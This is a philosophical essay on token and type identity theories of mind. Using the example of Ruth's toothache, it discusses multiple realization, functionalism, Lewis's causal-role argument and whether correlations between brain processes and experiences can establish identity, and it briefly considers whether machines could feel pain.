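Schneider (2011), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism Cannot Appeal to Token Identity*, reports that philosophers have largely lost interest in Davidson's kind of event. They now usually take the token thesis to mean that every instance of a mental property is an instance of a physical property. Schneider argues that this thesis is not open to non-reductive physicalists, the people who most wanted token identity. They believe that mental properties depend on physical ones but are not identical with them.

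Her argument deals separately with two views of what properties are. If properties are universals, many objects can share one property, so two red tomatoes have the very same redness. If properties are tropes, each tomato has its own redness, however alike the two are.

Suppose first that T and B are universals. An instance has the nature of its universal, so if T and B differ in nature, their instances do too, and by Leibniz's law no instance of T is an instance of B. Philosophers disagree about whether a universal's nature consists in an inner quality, causal powers or both, but Schneider thinks the result is the same in each case. For example, if B includes a power to excite certain neurons and T does not, the instance of B has a power that the instance of T lacks.

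Schneider considers the looser view that only some of a property's powers are essential to it. One instance could then have all the powers essential to T and all those essential to B. But the power to excite those neurons would be essential to it as an instance of B but not as an instance of T. Schneider finds it bizarre that one power could be both essential and inessential to the same thing.

The best reply is that a kind need not determine everything about its instances. A red thing need not be light red, but a particular instance of redness may be light red, and perhaps that instance could not have been dark. Calling lightness inessential to redness means only that other instances of redness can lack it. Similarly, the power to excite certain neurons could be inessential to toothaches in general but essential to the one Ruth had on Tuesday. There is a contradiction only if an instance's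 nature includes nothing beyond what each of its kinds requires, and a non-reductive physicalist can deny that. This reply seems enough to rebut the charge of incoherence, though it again treats B as one way of having a toothache.

Schneider agrees that token identity is coherent if properties are tropes. A type is then a set of similar tropes. Defenders of this view, such as David Robb and Douglas Ehring, say that the tropes in a physical type are exactly alike, whereas those in a mental type may be alike only in some respects, such as their causal role. So the trope that is Ruth's toothache can belong to a physical type and to a different mental type. But Schneider argues that if all the members of the mental type are physical tropes, the type is only another way to sort physical things. She regards this as reductive physicalism.

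Zhang thinks this conclusion also depends on how causation works. If a trope has its effects because laws apply to its type, the physical type seems to account for all of them. Ruth's toothache would then move her hand, but not because it is a toothache. Critics have made the same complaint about Davidson's theory. If the trope has its effects by being the trope it is, the complaint no longer makes sense, but mental types then have no effects, and the only mental things that do are identical with physical things. Zhang concludes that either way, token physicalism is a "shaky position" for anyone who wants mental properties to be both irreducible and effective.

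These are problems for people who want token identity without reduction. Someone who only wants to know whether Ruth's toothache is process N can accept Schneider's verdict on tropes and call the resulting view reductive. Marcus objects more directly in *Why There Are No Token States* that an instance of a mental property can no more be an instance of a different, physical property than an instance of whiteness can be an instance of blueness. But a thing can be both red and light red, even though it can't be both white and blue all over. Marcus would have to show that toothaches and brain activity are more like white and blue than like red and light red.

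### Counting states and counting aches

Philosophers often state the token thesis in terms of "token mental states". Marcus argues that there are no such things. On his view, many people can be in the same state, such as believing that Nixon was a genius, but Jones's belief is not a particular thing in addition to Jones and the state. His main evidence is that we can't count states or trace them through time as we can events and objects.

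We can ask whether Jones's kidneys are the ones Jones was born with. It is much harder to understand someone who asks whether Jones's belief about Nixon is the same one Jones had last year or a new one exactly like it. We can count the times Jones crossed the street, but if we try to count the times some Jell-O has been solid, we end up counting the times it became solid, which are events. Events can also remain unfinished. If a bull tramples Jones halfway across the street, Jones was crossing it but never crossed it, whereas anyone who was believing something did believe it.

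Marcus also points out that we can ask the same questions about a state's absence as about its presence, such as how long a table has been red or how long it has not been red. But it makes no sense to ask how many times he has not crossed a certain street. He thinks this is because a crossing is a particular thing and a state is not.

This is a serious problem for token identity about beliefs, but Marcus does not extend it to experiences, which he counts as events. Someone can feel a pin-prick of jealousy six times in a day, and Ruth can have two toothaches in a week. A token theorist about experiences can therefore accept his conclusion about beliefs and speak of events or processes instead of states. Marcus also rejects token identity for events, but for other reasons.

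However, toothaches fail some of Marcus's tests. If Ruth's tooth was aching, it ached, even if something cut the pain short. If it ached from noon to 12:10, it ached throughout every minute in between. In these ways, aching is more like believing than like crossing a street. We can count toothaches because they start and stop, but it may be unclear whether an ache that fades for five seconds and comes back is one toothache or two. Toothaches can exist despite unclear boundaries, as storms do, but the token theorist has to find a brain process whose boundaries match the ache's.

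*Token physicalism and functional individuation* raises a related difficulty. Token physicalists need to mark off each thing physically, without mentioning its function, but biologists often mark things off by what they do. Many neurons fire in Ruth's head at noon. If we can decide which of them belong to N only by asking which contribute to the pain, we don't have an independent physical event to identify with the toothache. One answer is that how we mark off a stretch of activity doesn't affect what it is. A surveyor may mark off a field by who owns it, but the field is still made of soil and rock. This is fair, but the theorist must still explain why one set of boundaries is the right one.

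### How much the thesis rules out

If the token thesis is true, Ruth's toothache is a process in her brain, not a further event which that process causes. But on Davidson's view of events, the thesis is compatible with property dualism. It even allows two physical events to be physically alike in every respect, in physically identical surroundings, when only one of them hurts.

A token theorist can exclude this last possibility by adding that mental characteristics supervene on physical ones, meaning that no two events can be alike in all physical respects but differ in some mental respect. Davidson says his view is consistent with supervenience, but he doesn't derive supervenience from his three principles. In *Mental and Physical Events*, McGinn calls token identity "hopelessly weak" on its own and complains that philosophers bring in supervenience to "bulk up" the theory without explaining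 why supervenience holds.

The thesis is weak but still controversial. Kripke argues that even a single pain can't be a brain event if that event could have occurred without hurting. McGinn, in *Mental Ontology*, finds it hard to understand how a particular pain could be physical. He contrasts pains with wrong actions. Wrongness is not a physical kind, but we can easily see how a particular wrong act is physical, because it consists in someone moving their body. Feeling a pain doesn't consist in a bodily movement, so we can't understand its relation to the physical world in the same way.

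Kim (2012), in *The very idea of token physicalism*, concludes that the thesis is "far too modest as a physicalism". He argues that a physicalist has to say something about what different pains have in common. They might all belong to one physical type, or to several physical types that play the same causal role. Kim is right if we want to know what a toothache is, and not only whether anything nonphysical was happening in Ruth. If we learned that her ache on Tuesday was process N and her ache on Wednesday was process O, we still wouldn't know what made both of them toothaches.

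## What type identity asserts

Type identity theorists can say what makes Tuesday's ache and Wednesday's ache both toothaches, namely that both are neural activity of a single kind. With T again for the property of having a toothache and B for the property of having that kind of activity, the thesis is

T = B

Two different concepts can refer to the same property, just as the two names of Venus refer to the same planet. Putnam (1975), *The nature of mental states*, gives the example of temperature, which is mean molecular kinetic energy (the average energy of the molecules' motion), although people can know that a stove is hot without knowing that there are molecules.

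### Three weaker claims

Three weaker claims are easy to mistake for this identity. In the table, L means "it is a law of nature that" and □ means "it is necessary that".

| Claim | In symbols | How it could be true if T and B were different |
|---|---|---|
| T and B always occur together | ∀x (Tx ↔ Bx) | By coincidence |
| A law of nature joins T and B | L ∀x (Tx ↔ Bx) | B always brings a separate property, T, with it |
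| T and B cannot occur apart | □ ∀x (Tx ↔ Bx) | Two properties have a necessary connection |

If all the red books in a library happen to be cookery books, and all its cookery books happen to be red, being red and being a cookery book are still two properties, since the librarian could buy a blue cookery book tomorrow. A law linking T and B would rule out such exceptions, but it would not make them one property either. Fodor (1974) points out in *Special Sciences* that there could be a law that mental and physical terms apply to the same creatures even if having a mental property were not a physical event. Dualists who accept what Smart called "nomological danglers" believe in such laws.

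The identity implies all three weaker claims. It is trivial, and necessary, that whatever has T has T:

□ ∀x (Tx ↔ Tx)

If T is B, we can write "B" in place of the second "T", and the result is the strongest of the three claims. (This assumes that both letters would name the same properties however things had turned out, which some identity theorists deny of the word "pain".)

Gozzano and Hill hold that an identity theorist can accept laws correlating pains with brain processes, despite Smart's remark that we cannot correlate Bill Sikes with Bill Sikes. On their account, a correlation law is a proposition that there is a case of X whenever, and only when, there is a case of Y. Such a proposition can be true, and a discovery, even if X turns out to be Y.

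### Triangular and trilateral

A figure is triangular if it has three angles and trilateral if it has three sides. Among closed figures with straight sides, every triangular figure is trilateral and vice versa. There could not be an exception, because each side ends at a corner where the next begins, so the figure must have as many corners as sides.

Yet there is a good case that these are two properties. Angles are not sides, and a figure's having three of one is not obviously the same fact as its having three of the other. If we drop the condition that the figure is closed, it can have one property without the other. For example, a zigzag of three straight lines has three sides but only two angles. We also needed a short proof to connect the two properties, whereas we need no proof that triangular figures are triangular.

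Philosophers who classify properties more coarsely say that being triangular and being trilateral are one property, which we can describe in two ways. On their view, properties are the same if the same things have them in every possible situation. Rayo's standard for "just is" sentences is similar, and it would let us say that to be triangular just is to be trilateral.

The coarse standard makes type identity easier to establish, but it also admits a view that Place and Smart wanted to reject. Suppose that B necessarily produced a non-physical ache, which nothing else could produce. T and B could then never occur apart, so by the coarse standard they would be one property. A defender of the standard can reply that no such necessary connection is possible between two separate things, but that is a substantial claim, and anyone who relies on it should say so. It seems safer to take type identity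 as the stronger thesis that there is only one property and therefore no connection to explain.

### Two kinds or many cases?

"Pain is C-fibre stimulation" could mean that the kind pain is identical to the kind C-fibre stimulation, or that each instance of pain is an instance of C-fibre stimulation. The first reading is like "Dodos are extinct", which is about a kind, since no individual dodo is extinct. The second is like "Dodos are birds", which is about each dodo.

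The generalization is weaker, even if we add that each C-fibre stimulation is a pain. Fodor considers sentences which imply that every event of having a psychological property is identical with some event of having a physical property, and vice versa. He thinks these sentences would make the two kinds coextensive, meaning that they have the same instances, but would not make them one kind. (On Kim's theory of events, they would.)

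If octopuses feel pain but have no C-fibres, the generalization is false. It might have been true if no creatures without C-fibres had ever evolved. But whether pain is the same kind as C-fibre stimulation can't depend on which animals happened to evolve. An identity theorist who means to identify kinds therefore has to consider creatures that don't exist as well as those that do.

### Octopuses and people

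Putnam used this requirement in an argument against the type theory, first published in 1967. An identity theorist, he says, has to find a physical-chemical state that any creature is in if and only if it is in pain. Mammals, reptiles and molluscs must all be able to be in this state, because "octopuses are mollusca, and certainly feel pain". The brain of a creature that can't feel pain must be physically incapable of being in that state. And if life on other planets can feel pain, the laws of nature must guarantee that it is in the same state when it does.

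Philosophers say that a physical state realizes a mental state if being in the physical state is, for the creature concerned, a way of being in the mental one. If different kinds of physical state realize one kind of mental state, the mental kind is multiply realized. Gozzano and Hill summarize the argument roughly as follows:

1. Many different creatures can be in pain, including members of other species and perhaps androids.
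2. If so, no single physical kind realizes pain in all of them.
3. If different physical kinds realize pain in different creatures, pain is not identical with any one of those kinds.
4. So pain is not identical with any physical kind.

The third premise follows from the logic of identity. *The Identity Theory*, a paper about properties such as elasticity, sets out the reasoning. A rubber band is elastic because it contains polymer chains, and a metal rod because its atoms form a lattice. If elasticity were identical with having polymer chains and also with having an atomic lattice, then having polymer chains would be having an atomic lattice, which is absurd. With B₁ for the state that realizes pain in people and B₂ for the one in octopuses, the argument is

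(P = B₁ ∧ P = B₂) → B₁ = B₂

Since B₁ and B₂ differ, P can't be both, and there is no reason to pick one of them.

Putnam does not claim to have proved the second premise. He notes that octopuses and mammals evolved almost identical eyes from different kinds of cells, so evolution might also have produced the same physical state for pain in both, and might do so everywhere in the universe. He calls this "an ambitious hypothesis". It becomes more ambitious if identity theorists apply it to every psychological state, because one exception would then refute them. For example, they would be wrong if hungry people and hungry octopuses were in different physical states. Those who apply type identity only to felt qualities avoid this problem, unless the exception is a felt quality too.

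### Functional states

Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. A functional state is one that we define by what leads to it and what it leads to. A coin-operated turnstile is a simple example:

| Present state | What happens | Next state | What the turnstile does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Someone inserts a coin | Unlocked | Releases the bar |
| Locked | Someone pushes | Locked | Stays put |
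| Unlocked | Someone inserts a coin | Unlocked | Keeps the coin |
| Unlocked | Someone pushes | Locked | Turns once |

The table contains everything that matters about being unlocked, without mentioning steel, springs or circuits. Putnam uses the same sort of table for organisms, but each entry gives the probability of the next state and of each movement. He suggests that a creature capable of pain must have something like a set of preferences, the ability to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage to its body. It is in pain when these sensors send signals of a kind it strongly prefers to avoid. He also requires that no part of the creature have this organization by itself, so that a swarm of bees does not count as a single thing in pain.

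Functionalism is also a claim about what pain is, in the sense that temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy. Putnam identifies the property of being in pain with a functional property instead of a neural one. He notes that this is compatible with dualism, because a body and a soul together could have the right functional organization. Most functionalists are physicalists, but they need another reason to exclude souls.

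Putnam's main evidence for functionalism is that we tell which animals are hungry, thirsty or in pain by their behaviour. We wouldn't call an animal thirsty if it made no effort to drink and did not stop once it had drunk enough. Similar behaviour is some reason to expect similar functional organization, but a much weaker reason to expect similar chemistry.

This is more convincing for thirst than for pain. Gozzano and Hill doubt that any set of causes and effects is present in all pains and in nothing else. Completely paralysed people can't wince or pull away. Babies have no beliefs about their pains, and masochists seek pain out. Patients with pain asymbolia, a rare condition caused by brain damage, say they still feel pain but no longer mind it. A functionalist can say that pain only typically has its usual effects, or can look for subtler effects inside the brain. But if a pain neither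 bothers a patient nor makes them try to stop it, it is hard to see why we should define pain by what it makes people do.

### Wampum and cheques

Fodor extended Putnam's argument to what he calls the special sciences, such as economics and psychology. Suppose that economists have found a law that S₁ events bring about S₂ events. To reduce it to physics in the traditional way, someone has to find physical kinds P₁ and P₂ and show that these are also laws:

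S₁x ↔ P₁x

S₂x ↔ P₂x

P₁x → P₂x

The first two are called bridge laws, because they connect the terms of economics with the terms of physics.

Fodor's example is Gresham's law about monetary exchanges, usually summarized as "bad money drives out good". Each exchange is a physical event, but some involve strings of wampum (shell beads), some dollar bills, and some signing a cheque. A physical description that fitted them all would be a long list joined by "or". A bridge law would also have to cover every possible kind of exchange, including payments in currencies that nobody has invented.

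An identity theorist might accept such a list and say that if pain is B₁ in people and B₂ in octopuses, then pain is the property of being in B₁ or B₂. Putnam says that this move "does not have to be taken seriously". Fodor rejects it because we can make up a property for any list of events, but scientific kinds have to appear in laws. For example, many things are moved to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but no science has a law about such events. Fodor thinks that the physical list for monetary exchanges would be equally useless to physicists.

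The list is also a poor account of what pains have in common. We would include the octopus's state only because the octopus is in pain when it is in that state, so the list can't explain why that state is painful. Armstrong later admitted that multiple realization might leave only token identity, with each mental type matched to an "indefinite disjunction of physical types".

However, pain differs from money in that two toothaches seem alike in how they feel, not only in what they make people do. A cheque and a string of wampum count as money because of what people do with them, and nobody expects them to be alike in any further way. The example of money therefore gives little support to multiple realization for experiences, though this doesn't show that the likeness between toothaches is neural.

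### Does the octopus feel the same?

Gozzano and Hill question whether Putnam was entitled to say that octopuses "certainly" feel pain. He could not have relied on similarities between octopus brains and ours, because his argument requires the brains to be very different. So he must have relied on behaviour, which can mislead. People with visual form agnosia, who can't recognize shapes by sight, can still hike over difficult terrain. An observer might wrongly infer that they see the shapes of rocks and branches as other hikers do.

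We also attribute minds to things far too easily. In a 1940s film by the psychologists Heider and Simmel, two triangles and a circle move around a screen, and viewers can hardly help seeing them as chasing, hiding and fighting. When viewers learn that the shapes have nothing inside them, they tend to withdraw these descriptions. Gozzano and Hill say that we react similarly when we learn that ants lack the neural structures that support pain in people.

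This is a fair criticism of the word "certainly", but it does little to defend the identity theory. An octopus has a complex nervous system, unlike the triangles in the film. Even if octopuses feel no pain, there could be other creatures that feel pain and have brains different from ours. A more promising reply is that if an octopus's brain is very different from Ruth's, any pain it has may feel different too, and so be a different kind of experience.

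### Human pain and Martian pain

Other identity theorists limit their claims to a species. Lewis (1994), in *Reduction of Mind*, considers identities of the form

M-in-K = P

where M is a mental state, K is a kind of creature and P is a physical state. Pain in human beings might be one physical state, and pain in Martians another. There is no contradiction in this, just as there is none in saying that the national currency is the yen in Japan and the peso in Mexico. Lewis stresses that these are still type identities, because many people can be in the same physical state at many different times. He therefore considers the retreat to token identity unnecessary.

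Lewis thinks "pain" means the state that occupies a certain causal role. Like Putnam, he thinks the role matters, but he identifies pain with whatever state occupies the role, not with the property of having some state that does. To allow for exceptions, he says the state need only typically occupy the role in creatures of the kind concerned. A Martian is in pain if it is in the state that typically has the causes and effects of pain in Martians. A human madman can be in pain even if his pain has none of the usual causes or effects, because he is in the state that has them in most humans.

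This treatment of the madman has a strange consequence. Suppose Ruth is in a state that works as pain in most people but as hunger in her and a few others. On Lewis's account, she is in pain. If everyone except those few people died, the state would then typically work as hunger, so Ruth's pain would turn into hunger without any change in her, which is hard to believe. But the problem comes from defining pain by its typical role, and someone can limit type identity to a species without accepting that definition.

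Kim defended identities limited to particular kinds of creature or structure. He compared pain with jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Mineralogists have no single theory of jade, but they can describe each mineral. On this view, "pain" might also name several kinds.

This fits jade well, because we can easily accept that two green stones have less in common than people used to think. It is harder to accept about pain. If Ruth and a Martian are both in pain, they both hurt, and that seems to be something they share. Lewis agrees that they share a property, being in whichever state occupies the pain role for one's kind. But he denies that this property is pain, since it is too miscellaneous to cause anything. Similarly, the property of being either fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora doesn't make meat cook. Lewis's answer won't satisfy someone who thinks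 all pains feel alike, since the limited thesis could explain what human pain is without explaining what pain in general is.

The thesis also depends on having the right kinds. If the same sort of ache involved different activity in different people, or in Ruth before and after a stroke, the theorist would have to divide the species further. After enough divisions, little would remain of the claim that there is one type.

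### How finely to sort brain states

Some apparent cases of multiple realization may come from describing brains in more detail than minds. Bechtel and Mundale, whom Gozzano and Hill quote, say that researchers have identified psychological states with "a coarse grain" and brain states with a fine one. If we count everything from a slight appetite to near-starvation as hunger, but treat any difference between two brains as a difference in kind, one mental kind will match many neural kinds. Mental and neural kinds might match much better if we sorted both with the same precision.

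Lewis makes a related point about two calculators with the same design. When adding a column of figures, each stores the number to be carried in one of two registers, chosen by a switch. In one calculator the switch selects register A, and in the other, register B. We could say that different states play the same role in the two machines, or that in both machines the role belongs to the state of whichever register the switch selects. We might describe people in the same way if some did a certain kind of thinking on the left side of the brain and others on the right.

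Hemmo and Shenker, in *Why Functionalism Is a Form of ‘Token-Dualism’*, go further and argue that genuine multiple realization would require something non-physical. Their model is statistical mechanics, which explains the behaviour of gases and other large systems in terms of their particles. Two samples of gas can have the same temperature even if no molecule in one moves exactly like any molecule in the other, because they share a physical property, the average energy of their molecules. On their view, if Ruth and an octopus are both in pain, they likewise share either a physical property, in which case type identity is safe, or something non-physical.

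A functionalist can reply that they share a pattern of causes and effects. These causes and effects are entirely physical in each of them, so nothing non-physical is needed. Hemmo and Shenker could answer that such a pattern is itself a physical property. But then they and the functionalist may differ mainly over what to call physical, and the identity Hemmo and Shenker defend would be much broader than the claim that pain is a kind of brain process.

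According to Polák and Marvan (2018), in *Neural Correlates of Consciousness Meet the Theory of Identity*, Polger and Shapiro's stricter test for multiple realization requires the same type of mental state to have realizers that differ in relevant ways. A key and an electronic card differ in this way because they open doors by different means, whereas a brass key and a steel key are only variations of one kind of opener. Polger and Shapiro argue that many famous examples are more like the two metal keys, including changes in the part of a monkey's brain that handles touch from its hand. In other examples, the brain differs in relevant ways but the mental state differs too.

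### The rewired ferrets

Polger and Shapiro apply this test to an experiment on ferrets, which von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000) reported in *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway*. As Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains, the researchers rewired only one side of each animal's brain, so that visual signals on that side travelled along the pathway for hearing to the auditory cortex. On the other side, visual signals went to the visual cortex as usual. The researchers then trained the ferrets to go one way when a light appeared to the normal side and the other way when they heard a sound.

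In the test, the researchers presented a light to the rewired side. If the ferrets experienced it as most like a sound, they should have gone to the side for sounds, but they went to the side for lights. Bioprocess Online (2000) reports that Sur told Reuters the work shows a "tremendous capacity for vision to be mediated by new areas of the brain".

On one reading, this is multiple realization, because auditory cortex realized seeing in these ferrets, while visual cortex normally does. Polger and Shapiro point out that the rewired ferrets were significantly worse at telling visual stimuli apart. They conclude that rewired and normal ferrets had different visual states, so the experiment does not show one mental state with two realizers.

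That conclusion is right for the more specific kinds of visual experience, but it doesn't settle the matter for seeing in general. A short-sighted person who takes off her glasses can distinguish fewer things, but she still sees. A better reply for the identity theorist is that the auditory cortex may have become more like visual cortex. Sharma and colleagues published a companion paper in the same volume of *Nature*, *Induction of visual orientation modules in the auditory cortex*. Orientation modules are groups of cells that respond to lines at particular angles, and are typical of visual cortex. If the two areas worked in the same way, the ferrets had the same kind of neural process in an unusual place.

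The test also offered the ferrets only two choices, so it shows that they treated the light as more like a light than a sound, but not that it looked to them as it would to other ferrets. Both readings assume that the animals' behavior is some evidence of what they experienced.

### What makes two brain processes the same type

The ferrets show how much depends on what we count as one type of brain process. Polák and Marvan complain that neither philosophers nor neuroscientists have been very careful about this. Is pain a type, with bee-sting pain as one instance, or is bee-sting pain a type with its own instances?

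They answer that there are types at many levels. The most general types of experience include pain, taste and vision. Pain divides into types such as sharp pain and throbbing pain, sharp pain divides into narrower types, and the narrowest are what they call minimal types. Two experiences belong to the same minimal type if the subject can't tell them apart, or can barely do so. An experience's type depends only on how it feels, so if Ruth feels no difference between the prick of a needle and the prick of a knife, the two pricks belong to one minimal type, even though different objects caused them.

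Brain processes need types at matching levels. Polák and Marvan propose sorting them by mechanism, meaning the pattern of activity that is enough for a given type of experience. Location is a useful guide for researchers but does not define the type, because a mechanism can move to a neighbouring area after an injury and remain the same mechanism. For example, they match pain in general with activity in a system that probably includes parts of the prefrontal and insular cortex, and taste in general with activity in the primary gustatory cortex.

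They think this removes much of the force of Putnam's argument. A general type such as pain can allow for a lot of variation in the brain, just as it does in how pains feel. The narrower the type of experience, the less plausible it is that very different brains could share it. Few people would insist that an octopus could taste exactly what a wine drinker tastes in a glass of Primitivo.

A detail of this proposal fails because indistinguishability is not transitive. Ruth might be unable to tell pain a from pain b, or b from c, but able to tell a from c. If all three belonged to one minimal type, that type would contain pains that feel different to her, but if they didn't, two pains she can't tell apart would belong to different types. The theorist therefore needs to define minimal types by how pains feel and treat Ruth's ability to distinguish them only as evidence.

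Polák and Marvan also require only that the neural mechanism be sufficient for the experience, and decline to say that it is necessary. Type identity requires both, because if T is B, nobody can have a toothache without B. The general form Polák and Marvan give for correlations runs in both directions, which seems to be what their theory needs.

A more serious worry concerns the recommendation to sort experiences and brain processes together and to prefer classifications that make the two match. Some adjustment is reasonable, since chemists also revised their classification of substances as they learned what the substances were made of. But if researchers could always merge two neural types when the experiences seemed alike, and split a type of experience when the brains seemed different, no result could count against type identity. They therefore need independent evidence that two neural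 mechanisms are the same, such as a theory of how the mechanisms work that also explains things other than reports of experience.

### Silicon

Type identity and functionalism differ over whether a machine could have a toothache. *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a report on AI consciousness (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), contrasts type identity with functionalism, under which the causal role that defines a mental state "may be realised in radically different ways than in biology".

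If toothache is a kind of activity that can occur only in neurons, a silicon system with the same functional organization as Ruth can't have a toothache, however it behaves. Polák and Marvan suggest that artificial systems may have no experiences, because they have no brains. But an identity theorist who defines the neural kind broadly enough, for example by a pattern of electrical activity, would have to check whether the silicon system has that pattern.

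If the identity holds only within a species, a machine can't have human toothache, but it might have its own kind of pain. Lewis allows that a pattern of currents on a silicon chip could occupy the causal role of a mental state. So this limited thesis leaves open whether machines feel pain until someone finds out which of their states, if any, occupies the role of pain.

Functionalists should say that the system has a toothache if it has Ruth's organization at the level of detail they think matters. They need not say the same of a machine that merely talks like someone in pain. Chandaria and colleagues consider several levels, from outward behaviour to the way an organism interacts with its surroundings. In their illustrative calculations for current language models, the probability of consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on which level they treat as decisive and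 how they read the evidence. They warn that this range shows how much the result depends on the assumptions, and is not an estimate of how likely the models are to be conscious.

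## What could turn a correlation into an identity

Suppose neuroscientists find that people have toothaches whenever, and only when, they have neural activity of a certain kind, B. This would not show that toothache is B, because several other hypotheses predict the same correlation. Most of them also predict, as the identity hypothesis does, that if a surgeon started B directly in someone with healthy teeth, that person would have a toothache.

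| Hypothesis | Why toothache and B go together | If a surgeon starts B directly |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Something else produces both | B occurs without an ache |
| Causation | B produces the ache | The ache occurs |
| Basic law | A law of nature joins them, though neither produces the other | The ache occurs |
| Identity | There is only one thing | The ache occurs |

The surgeon could rule out a common cause, but would get the same result whether B causes toothaches, accompanies them by a law of nature, or is identical to them. Timing wouldn't help much. If B caused the ache, we might expect the ache to start slightly later than B, but researchers can find out when it started only from what Ruth says or does. A short delay before she presses a button fits all three hypotheses, because her brain needs time to produce the movement.

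Smart thought observation could show that experiences are correlated with processes in the brain and not in the heart or liver, which lack the right sort of complexity. But he thought no conceivable experiment could decide between materialism and epiphenomenalism, the view that brain processes cause experiences and experiences have no physical effects. Moving from correlation to identity therefore requires an argument as well as data.

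### Lightning and the tides

Place asked what leads us to treat two sets of observations as observations of one event. We can walk towards a cloud and see that it is made of droplets, but we cannot do anything like this with an experience. However closely Ruth attends to her toothache, she will never notice nerve impulses crossing her synapses, the junctions between neurons. Lightning is a better comparison than a cloud, because nobody can see the electric charges by looking harder at the flash.

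Place uses the moon and the tides to show that a regular correlation is not enough to establish identity. Tide levels follow the phases of the moon, but we regard them as two separate things that are causally connected, and nobody thinks that a record of one is a record of the other. On Place's criterion, scientific and everyday observations are of the same event when the scientific ones, together with the relevant theory, "provide an immediate explanation" of what ordinary people observe. Lightning meets this criterion because electric charges moving through the air produce the sort of light that makes people report a flash. The moon affects the tide, but it doesn't directly affect the person who measures the tide. So to show that toothache is brain process B, scientists would have to explain people's reports of toothache by what B does in their brains.

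This is useful advice for scientists, but meeting the criterion doesn't guarantee an identity. "Immediate" can't mean nearest in the chain of causes, because activity in an observer's retina is nearer to the report of lightning than the charges are, and that activity isn't the lightning. Similarly, activity in the parts of Ruth's brain that control speech is the nearest cause of her saying "My tooth aches", but it is not her toothache.

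An epiphenomenalist can also agree that B explains everything Ruth says about her tooth, but add that B has a painful by-product that explains nothing. We wouldn't take a similar claim about lightning seriously, because we use the word "lightning" for whatever in the sky makes people see a flash. Place needs a reason to treat "toothache" the same way, or some other reason to reject the by-product. Smart rejected it because he thought it made the world needlessly complicated.

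### Simplicity

Smart's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The identity theory and dualism fit the facts equally well.
2. No philosophical argument forces us to accept dualism.
3. Dualism requires a large number of basic laws linking brain processes to sensations, which we would have to take on trust.
4. When two theories fit the facts equally well, we should accept the simpler one.
5. So we should accept the identity theory.

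The laws in the third premise are the ones by which Feigl's "nomological danglers" would dangle from the rest of science. Smart compares dualism with the nineteenth-century naturalist Philip Gosse's theory that God created the earth in about 4000 BC with fossils already in the rocks. No scientist would take this theory seriously, even though no evidence could count against it. Palaeontologists can explain the shape of a pterodactyl's bones by its evolution from earlier animals, whereas Gosse had to accept that shape, and millions of similar facts, without explanation.

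The main objection is that the identity theory may not be simpler. Lewis (1966), in *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, mentions Richard Brandt's view that it is not clearly more economical than a certain kind of dualism. A type identity theorist needs a separate identity for each kind of experience, so the list of identities could be as long as the dualist's list of laws. But the dualist needs experiences in addition to brain processes, and laws to connect them, whereas the identity theorist needs no law connecting toothache to B if they are the same thing.

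A dualist can also try to do without the laws about billions of neurons that Smart found incredible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers does this by supposing that felt qualities consist of simple "proto-qualia", which basic laws connect to the fundamental entities of physics. Those laws could be few and simple, though Chalmers would still have to explain how proto-qualia combine to form a toothache. Smart's argument is therefore most effective against dualists who need a new law for every kind of sensation.

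If the argument works, it supports type identity, because the unwanted laws are about kinds. If each toothache were a brain process but being a toothache were a further, non-physical property, we would still need laws to determine which brain processes have that property. McGinn similarly says that if mental types are physical types, "of course you can't have one without the other", whereas token identity leaves their connection unexplained.

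### Does an identity explain a correlation?

Some recent identity theorists, including Brian McLaughlin, claim that identity is the best explanation of the correlation, and not just the simplest theory that fits it. Eronen (2014), in *Hypothetical Identities*, sets out their argument:

1. For every type of experience, there is a type of physical state such that a being is in one if and only if it is in the other, and this is no accident.
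2. Type identity would explain this.
3. No other explanation is as good.
4. So type identity is true.

Kim rejects the second premise. If toothache is B, then "People have toothaches when and only when they have B" states the same fact as "People have B when and only when they have B". The identity lets us rewrite the correlation, but rewriting a fact does not explain it. Kim says scientists usually explain a correlation by finding one underlying process or a common cause, and do not generally try to identify the correlated properties with each other.

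McLaughlin replies with an example from physics. In 1865 James Clerk Maxwell found that electromagnetic waves should travel at almost exactly the measured speed of light, and concluded that light consists of such waves. McLaughlin says this identity explains why light waves are present when and only when electromagnetic waves are.

Eronen answers that Maxwell wanted to explain why light and electromagnetic waves have the same speed, not why they occur together. Maxwell's hypothesis also led to further tests. In the 1880s Heinrich Hertz showed that electromagnetic waves reflect, refract and interfere, as light does. But the claim that toothache is B leads to no test that could distinguish it from its philosophical rivals. Eronen adds that properties that always occur together are often distinct. For example, a particle is a fermion if and only if it has half-integer spin, but he denies that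 these are one property.

Kim is right that an identity doesn't explain a correlation the way a mechanism does, but it can still be the answer to a question from someone who has mistaken one thing for two. If a detective wonders why Bill Sikes is always nearby when the burglar strikes, "He is the burglar" is a complete answer. Fermions don't undermine this, because physicists can derive their connection with spin from deeper principles and don't need an identity to explain it.

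Eronen's point about testing is harder to answer, but Maxwell's case is less different than it looks. Hertz's results also fit the hypothesis that two sets of waves always travel together and behave alike. No experiment ruled this out, but physicists had no use for a second set of waves that did nothing the first didn't already do. So even in physics, the last step from matching properties to identity depends on simplicity, and the argument from best explanation adds little to Smart's argument.

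### Causal roles

Lewis wanted a stronger foundation for the identity theory than economy. He argued that anyone who accepts two premises is already committed to it:

1. By definition, an experience is the state that has certain typical causes and effects.
2. Physical events have only physical explanations, in so far as they have explanations at all.

The typical effects of a toothache include physical events, such as wincing and holding one's jaw. By the second premise, nothing non-physical explains these events. So whatever has the causes and effects of a toothache is physical, and a state of the nervous system is the only plausible candidate.

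Lewis compares toothaches with a combination lock on a bicycle chain. To be unlocked, for such a lock, is to be in the state that setting the right combination typically causes, and that typically causes the lock to open when someone pulls it gently. Someone who takes the lock apart finds a row of slotted discs. Setting the combination lines up the slots, and when the slots are in line the lock opens. So for these locks, having the slots in line is being unlocked. Nobody needs to add that this is the simplest theory. With R for the causal role of toothache, the argument has the same form:

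toothache = the state that occupies R

B = the state that occupies R

∴ toothache = B

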